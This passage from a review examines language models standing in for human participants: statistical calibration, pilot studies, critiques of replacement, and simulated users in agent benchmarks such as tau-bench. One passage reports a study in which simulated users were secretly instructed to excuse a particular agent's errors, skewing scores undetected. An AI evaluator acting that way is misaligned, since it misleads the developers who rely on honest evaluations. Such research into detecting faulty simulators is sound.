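Choosing among setups can also make a simulation look more accurate than it is. If a researcher tries many prompts and reports how well the best one matches the human data, part of that match is luck. A fairer test would fix the setup first and then compare its results with human data that played no part in the choice. Publishing the results of all reasonable setups would also help, because readers could see whether the conclusion depends on one of them. Repeating the simulation with the same setup would not help, because it can reproduce the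 same misleading match.

### Correcting simulations with human answers

Statistical calibration accepts that the model makes errors and measures them. The researcher asks n people a question and simulates each of them, which gives a human answer, $Y_i$, and a simulated one, $f_i$, for every person in this shared sample. The researcher then simulates N more people from the same population, with answers $\tilde f_j$. The calibrated mean is the average of these extra answers plus the average human-minus-model error:

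$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Suppose 10,000 simulated players contribute 50% of their tokens on average. In a sample of 100 people, the average contribution is 40%, while their simulated counterparts contribute 52%. The model overestimates contributions by 12 points, so the calibrated mean is 50 − 12 = 38%. This is lower than the sample's 40% because the simulated counterparts contributed 2 points more than simulated players in general, which suggests that the people in the sample were slightly more generous than the population.

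The model's average bias cancels out. If μ is the average simulated answer in the population, the expected value of the formula is μ + E[Y] − μ, which is E[Y], the human average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the model is, but a bad model can make it very imprecise. A method called prediction-powered inference limits this damage by giving the simulations a weight, λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y-\lambda\left(\bar f-\bar{\tilde f}\right)$$

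Here the bars mark averages, so $\bar f$ is the average simulated answer in the shared sample and $\bar{\tilde f}$ the average among the extra simulations. A weight of 1 gives the calibrated mean above, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. If the number of extra simulations is unlimited, their average has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2-2\lambda\,r\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n},$$

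where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and r is the correlation between a person's answer and the simulated one. This is smallest when $\lambda=r\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$. Substituting that weight gives

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma_Y^2(1-r^2)}{n}.$$

The mean of an ordinary sample of m people has variance $\sigma_Y^2/m$. Setting the two equal shows that n people with simulations are worth

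$$m=\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

people without them.

| Correlation, r | What 100 people are worth with the best weight | With a weight of 1 and equal spread | Narrowing of the confidence interval with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 63 | 2% |
| 0.35 | 114 | 77 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 278 | 250 | 40% |

At a correlation of 0.2, roughly the average for Peng and colleagues' twins, unlimited simulations add as much precision as four extra people per hundred. Giving the simulations a weight of 1 would make the estimate less precise than using the human data alone. If building a twin takes hours of interviews or questionnaires, recruiting four more people would be far cheaper, though a researcher who already has the twins could still benefit.

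With the best weight, the gain depends only on the correlation. A model's answers can be far off on average, or vary much less than people's, without reducing the gain. Many methods for making simulated averages or distributions look more human therefore don't improve calibration unless they also make the model better at predicting how people differ.

The correlation of 0.85 from Hewitt and colleagues does not belong in this formula, because it describes how predicted effects vary across experiments, whereas r describes how answers vary across people. Using 0.85 by mistake would make 100 people seem equivalent to 360. To estimate an experimental effect, a researcher can calibrate the mean in each condition and subtract one from the other, so the relevant correlations are those within each condition.

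Published gains have been small. In *The Mixed Subjects Design* (2025), Broska, Howes and van Loon combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. This gave an effective sample size of at most 11,275 human decisions. If the formula for a mean applies roughly to their estimates, the correlation between human and simulated decisions was about 0.35, and even unlimited simulations would have raised the effective sample size only to about 11,400. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) started with 100 human responses to large social surveys and increased the effective sample size by up to 14%.

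Better models could raise these figures, but unpredictable human behaviour sets a limit. In Park and colleagues' economic games, people's repeated choices correlated at only 0.44 with their first ones. If the changes were random, no predictor could correlate with a single choice at more than the square root of 0.44, or about 0.66. Even perfect twins would then make a study of 100 people only as informative as one of 179. The Opus 5.5 twins built from interviews had a correlation of 0.11, which makes 100 people as informative as 101.

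### What calibration assumes

The people in the shared sample and the extra simulated people must come from the same population, or the researcher must know how to reweight one group to resemble the other. If the human participants are all students, calibration gives an unbiased estimate for students. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) developed a method for samples that differ from the target population. It requires a correct model of either how the samples differ or how people answer, but doesn't require both.

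The model also must not have been trained on the shared sample. Choosing a prompt because it fits the human answers in that sample causes a similar problem, so researchers should choose it using separate human data. If they do, a badly chosen prompt makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This is an advantage over using simulated data alone, but the results can still mislead if a researcher calibrates 625 versions and reports the most striking one.

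Other methods need different assumptions. Egami and colleagues' design-based supervised learning requires the researcher to know each case's chance of being in the human sample. For a simple average, it amounts to using a weight of 1. Ludwig and colleagues instead use the shared sample to learn how the model's error depends on the person and the question, then subtract the predicted error from each simulated answer. Their method works only if the researcher learns this relationship accurately.

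The usual confidence intervals are reliable only when the samples are large enough, and no method guarantees an accurate estimate from any single sample. Hullman and colleagues therefore ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the model's errors would be just as satisfied with the human data alone. At the correlations found so far, the answer will often be yes. Adding simulated responses makes more sense where human responses are very expensive and a small gain in precision matters, as in some health research.

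The formula is harder to apply to strategic and emotional tasks because it treats each case as independent. Two people in a dispute affect each other, so each case has to be a whole conversation. Each simulated dispute would also have to be modelled on a particular human pair. The simulated buyers and sellers in the jersey study were not modelled on particular people, so their outcomes could not have predicted which human disputes would end in agreement and would not have improved calibration.

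Calibration is more promising for labelling what people have written. Human coders usually agree about a text more than survey respondents agree in their answers, so a model can predict the coders' labels more accurately. In a study of real disputes, researchers could have a model label the tactics in every message, have people label a random sample, and use the difference between the two sets of labels on that sample to correct the model's totals.

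### Pilots and study design

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports using simulations now in pilots and exploratory research, and expects wider uses later. It regards the main obstacles as solvable: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user, matching human behaviour through a process unlike a human's, and failure to generalise. It argues that an early mistake does little harm if researchers later test the result on people. Even Prolific, an online survey platform that sells access to human participants, accepts some exploratory use. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, the company compared 996 Americans with simulated respondents and concluded that simulations can suggest directions but cannot replace measurement.

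The harm from a mistaken pilot result depends on how researchers use the pilot. Suppose a researcher has 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and runs human studies only on those that produce a significant effect in simulation. At the highest rates Cui and colleagues found, about 8 true hypotheses and 75 false ones would pass, so about 10% of those that passed would be true, the same share as before screening. A small human pilot that detected only 30% of real effects, with the usual 5% false-positive rate, would pass about 3 true hypotheses and 4 or 5 false ones. It would miss more real effects, but around 40% of the hypotheses it passed would be true.

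Ranking hypotheses by the size of the simulated effect should work better than relying on significance, and Hewitt and colleagues' correlation gives some reason to trust a ranking of very different treatments. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their simulated rankings alongside the later human results, which would show how coarse the rankings are. Testing a few of the rejected hypotheses on people would also help, because researchers would otherwise not discover which real effects the simulation had missed.

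Planning a sample size from simulated effects is riskier. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 98 people in each of two conditions. If the simulation doubled the effect and the true value is 0.2, the experiment needs about 392 per condition. With only 98 per condition, the chance of detecting the effect is about 29%, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the idea had failed.

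Simulated participants can also test a questionnaire before people see it. They may catch a contradictory instruction or a broken sequence of questions, but they are poor at predicting what people will find confusing. GPT-4o treated a price of zero as an error, which few shoppers would do, and digital twins made no mistakes on questions that people got wrong.

The safest uses don't require the model to resemble people. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman proposes using a model to challenge a researcher's expectations. The researcher describes several possible results, such as a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few people, and the model writes code to generate data for each. The researcher then checks whether the planned analysis can distinguish between them. Invented data work well here because nobody treats them as evidence about people.

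### The case against replacement

Zhicheng Lin (2025), in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, argues that replacing people with models rests on six mistakes about what models are: equating text prediction with human intelligence, treating a model as the average human, taking a match with human behaviour as an explanation of it, attributing human qualities to the model, reducing people to their identities, and substituting model output for human evidence.

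The objection about text prediction is weakest against the uses discussed here. A formula that forecasts elections doesn't think like a voter either, but researchers can still use it if its forecasts are good. The objection matters more when someone claims to have learned how people think. Lin and the critics of Centaur both point out that matching human behaviour doesn't explain it, and this is true even if a model predicts perfectly.

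Researchers who ask a model to explain its choices risk attributing human qualities to it. The model's stated reasons can leave out parts of the prompt that changed its answer, though people's explanations of their own behaviour are often wrong too. One advantage of models is that researchers can inspect and alter their internal activations. Hullman and colleagues suggest using this access to generate ideas about what people might be reacting to, then testing those ideas in human studies.

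The evidence supports Lin on averages and identities. Simulated participants often miss the human average, and they vary too little around it. Hullman and colleagues also cite a study in which models' descriptions of belonging to a demographic group resembled outsiders' ideas of the group more than its members' own accounts. This is a reason not to simulate hard-to-reach groups, one of the uses that supporters find most attractive. But the objection concerns the size of an error, which better personal data can reduce, as Park and colleagues found with their twins on survey questions.

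Calibration avoids the mistake of substituting model output for human evidence, because the human sample determines what the estimate converges to. Lin also accepts simulations for role-play and for testing ideas quickly, provided that researchers check the output against human data. In practice, this is close to what Anthis and colleagues recommend for now. They and Lin disagree mainly about whether better models could eventually justify wider use.

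Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. If the aim is to predict an election result, it is fine to use a model instead of talking to voters, because the count will show whether the model was right. A measurement of what people think today has no such check, and a model's answer is only a prediction of what that measurement would have been.

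Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic survey data with same-day polling averages as forecasts of 14 US Senate races in November 2026. The synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root mean square), and the polling averages missed it by 6.4. Verasight has a commercial interest in that result, and 14 races are too few to show that polling averages will always do better. The simulations came fairly close, but on a question with decades of past results to learn from, which a new experiment doesn't have.

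## Simulated users in the testing of AI systems

Developers also test and train AI systems with simulated users, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation. When a simulated user behaves unrealistically, the error affects the score of the system being tested, where it is hard to notice.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer service agents, models that can act through software, for example by cancelling an order. One model plays the customer of an online shop or an airline, and the model under test plays the agent. The customer's prompt contains an instruction that the agent can't see. The agent gets the company's policy and access to its database, and has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them.

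In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. In the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and very brief.

A rule then scores the conversation:

$$r=r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}}$$

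Each term is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the database ends up exactly as expected, here with the bottle returned and nothing else changed. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the expected information, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The rule is fast to apply and consistent, but an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, notes that some of the original tasks are still unsolvable or have no single correct outcome.

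### How an unrealistic customer biases the score

Suppose some customers give all the relevant details at once and others give them only when asked. If q is the share of forthcoming customers, agent a's score is

$$S(a)=q\,s_F(a)+(1-q)\,s_T(a),$$

where $s_F$ and $s_T$ are its success rates with forthcoming and terse customers. If the share among simulated customers is q′ instead, the score is wrong by

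$$(q'-q)\,\bigl(s_F(a)-s_T(a)\bigr).$$

Suppose 30% of real customers are forthcoming and the rest are terse, while 90% of simulated customers are forthcoming. Agent A succeeds with 90% of forthcoming customers and 50% of terse ones, while agent B succeeds with 80% and 70%. With real customers, A scores 62% and B scores 73%. With simulated ones, A scores 86% and B scores 79%, so the simulation inflates both scores and ranks the wrong agent first. If terse customers lowered both agents' success rates by the same number of percentage points, the simulation would still inflate the scores but would rank the agents correctly.

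### People in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people in the United States. Three people acted out each of the 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 models play the same customers.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. The simulated customers also wrote differently from people, as the figures for GPT-4o show.

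| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as offering an email address instead | 8.4% | 19.1% |

After each conversation, the customers filled in a survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance by 18%. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, although the paper calls simulated feedback uniformly more positive.

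The researchers combined their measures into a User-Sim Index (USI) from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI}=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}}{6}$$

The four D terms cover communication style, how customers release information, how they ask for or give clarification, and how they react to errors. Each term is the average of several scores, which compare a simulated figure, M, with a human one, H, using the formula 200 × min(M, H)/(M + H). For example, the politeness figures in the table give a score of 48 out of 100. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers across tasks of different difficulty. Eval measures how closely the survey ratings agree.

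The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the USI, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. A high USI doesn't guarantee accurate test scores, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a USI of only 60.3, but its calibration error of 0.081 was the same as that between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a higher USI, 73.5, but twice Claude's calibration error. The D terms also mostly compare averages, so they can miss reduced variance.

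It is less clear why the simulated customers made the tasks easier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that the customers volunteer information and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes. Jain and Sandhu (2026) found in *UserProxyBench* that simulated customers most often broke their instructions by disclosing information too early. The agent's success rate differed little when this happened, and was on average 4 points lower. Agents that succeeded also made about one fewer tool call when the customer had volunteered information. These comparisons between conversations are not an experiment on disclosure, but they suggest that other behaviour accounts for most of the inflation in success rates.

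### Dialect, age and country

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) examined whether simulated customers represent some groups better than others. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, measured with a simulated customer, so the average success rate in simulation was 50%.

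| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap between the two US groups remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew to 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. All speakers of this dialect were Black and all speakers of Standard American English were white, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from wording. The differences between countries were not significant.

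The agent's overall success rate with US participants was 45.2%, about 5 points below the simulated average. The gap was small because larger errors on different groups of tasks partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%.

Even a perfect simulation would have produced some of this mismatch. The researchers sorted each task into a group using only five simulated runs, so a task the agent completes 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of ending up in the 0% group. When they reran the tasks with a less polite simulated customer, 11 of the 18 changed groups.

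The evidence for differences in conversation is stronger. Simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. They asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people overall and 4.3% for Nigerians. Training models to be good assistants probably contributes to the politeness. Adding an Indian name and city to the prompt brought the simulated results closer to those of Indian participants, but adding a Kenyan name and city made the match with Kenyan participants worse.

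Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each type. The customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of the conversations with human participants and 40.0% of those with simulated users. This points to a weakness in both user studies, because the participants were following someone else's instructions. A participant who forgets that the customer wanted the cheapest lamp fails the task, while a real shopper who chose another lamp would get it. The human success rates may therefore be lower than they would be with real customers, which would make the simulated users look too easy by comparison.

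### Whether the ranking survives

Both studies show that simulated customers can shift an agent's score, but not whether they change the ranking of agents, because the people in each study talked to only one agent.

Other studies compare one simulated customer with another. Jain and Sandhu tested GPT-5.5 as the agent with different simulated customers, and its average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tested four agents with three versions of Claude Sonnet as the customer. One agent's score on shopping tasks rose from 57.0% with Sonnet 4 to 80.7% with Sonnet 5. Every agent scored highest with Sonnet 5 in every type of task, so much of the error was common to all four agents. The ranking of the agents stayed the same on telecom tasks, but which agent scored highest on airline tasks depended on the customer.

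Comparisons with human rankings are more informative. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine AI assistants on maths problems or documents. When GPT-4o simulated the users with a basic prompt, the rank correlation between the resulting ratings of the assistants and human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. Giving GPT-4o detailed profiles of the users, drawn from their real conversations, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. However, the researchers calculated these correlations across combinations of assistant and difficulty level or document type. If harder problems lower every assistant's ratings, the correlation can be high even when the simulation ranks the assistants in the wrong order.

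*EIBench* (2026) tests how well models respond to users' emotions. Its rankings from two simulators correlated at 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking by people who talked to pairs of anonymous models. But the two models people ranked highest were only in the middle of both simulated rankings. A simulation like this could therefore separate strong systems from weak ones but fail to identify the best one.

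A simulated user can also favour one system. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, including an instruction to excuse a particular agent's errors. That instruction changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the evaluation methods from four earlier studies detected it. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults, though the researchers applied it to work on apps and documents instead of customer service. Their own method detected all ten, but its population-level measures missed users who stopped too early. Simulated users normally talk for longer than people, so stopping early made them look more human.

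The same researchers compared six simulators with 351 real sessions. One simulator best reproduced the ranking of agents, but another behaved most like the users, so developers need to check ranking and behaviour separately.

### Models trained to act as users

Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The model became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

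Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the human side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Given a general goal and the conversation so far, the model writes the user's next message or ends the conversation. They started from a base model, which worked better than an instruction-tuned one.

On several measures, UserLM-8b came much closer to people than GPT-4o did. In opening messages, 94.6% of its words were unique, compared with 94.0% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o. It was also far better at recognising when a real user would have stopped. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) likewise found that UserLM-8b was generally closer to real users than other simulated users were, as the others were too easily satisfied and gave too much positive feedback.

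GPT-4o scored 74.6% as the assistant on maths and coding problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they had no human score to compare it with. UserLM-8b conveyed less of the necessary information and often added demands that were not in the task, such as a particular name for a function. Some of the drop may therefore come from the simulator's mistakes.

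UserLM-8b simulated τ-bench customers poorly, with a USI of 62.0. It gave nearly twice as many identifying details per message as people did and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It was trained on open-ended chats in which people pursued their own goals, which is poor preparation for following a detailed script.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, provide stronger evidence for training simulators on human messages, because people judged the resulting assistants. They trained copies of a small assistant in conversations with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks. People chose the assistant trained with a simulator based on real messages over the original assistant in 58% of comparisons. They chose the one trained with an ordinary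 role-playing model over the original in 51%, no better than chance. In an automated test, using a larger simulator produced a better assistant only when the simulator had been trained on real messages. The study covers one small family of assistants, and it shows that such simulators help with training but not that they give accurate test scores.

### Distressed, angry and persuadable users

Safety tests use simulated users because it would be unethical to expose vulnerable people to a chatbot that might harm them. How realistic these users need to be depends on what the test is meant to show. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in reply to a message that a real person could plausibly send, the failure is real even though a model wrote the message. But the failure rate in simulated conversations is a poor estimate of the real risk unless the simulated users behave like real ones. A good result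 is also weak evidence of safety if the simulated users state their distress more clearly than real people do.

Researchers have often validated the scoring more thoroughly than the simulated users. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a model played 30 distressed personas, and human annotators checked the automated safety scores but not the realism of the personas. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated vulnerable users, but describes those users as approximations not calibrated to real patients.

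Some teams have asked clinicians to judge realism. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which proposes a safety test for mental health chatbots, clinicians found a small set of early simulated users highly realistic. A later paper on the same test, *VERA-MH* (2026), warns against relying on such ratings because clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, and people usually write to chatbots more directly. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), four clinicians compared two candidate simulators of teenagers using 10 conversations, knowing that all of them were simulated. This comparison can help choose the more convincing simulator, but it can't show how closely either resembles real teenagers. *SAFE-Teen* also cites evaluations that compared simulated patients with text written by people, which is a more direct check.

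Simulations of angry users can err in either direction. Simulated τ-bench customers accused the agent of wrongdoing less than people did, but in the jersey disputes, models wrote angrier messages than people did. A developer therefore can't correct this by always making simulated users angrier.

Simulated users may also be too easy to persuade. Naous and colleagues had an assistant say that it didn't know the answer to a question and suggest another topic. GPT-4o, playing the user, kept to its original question in 71% of cases, compared with 95% for UserLM-8b. There is no human figure for this test, but if people keep to their questions as often as UserLM-8b does, a test with role-playing models would exaggerate how easily a chatbot can steer people.
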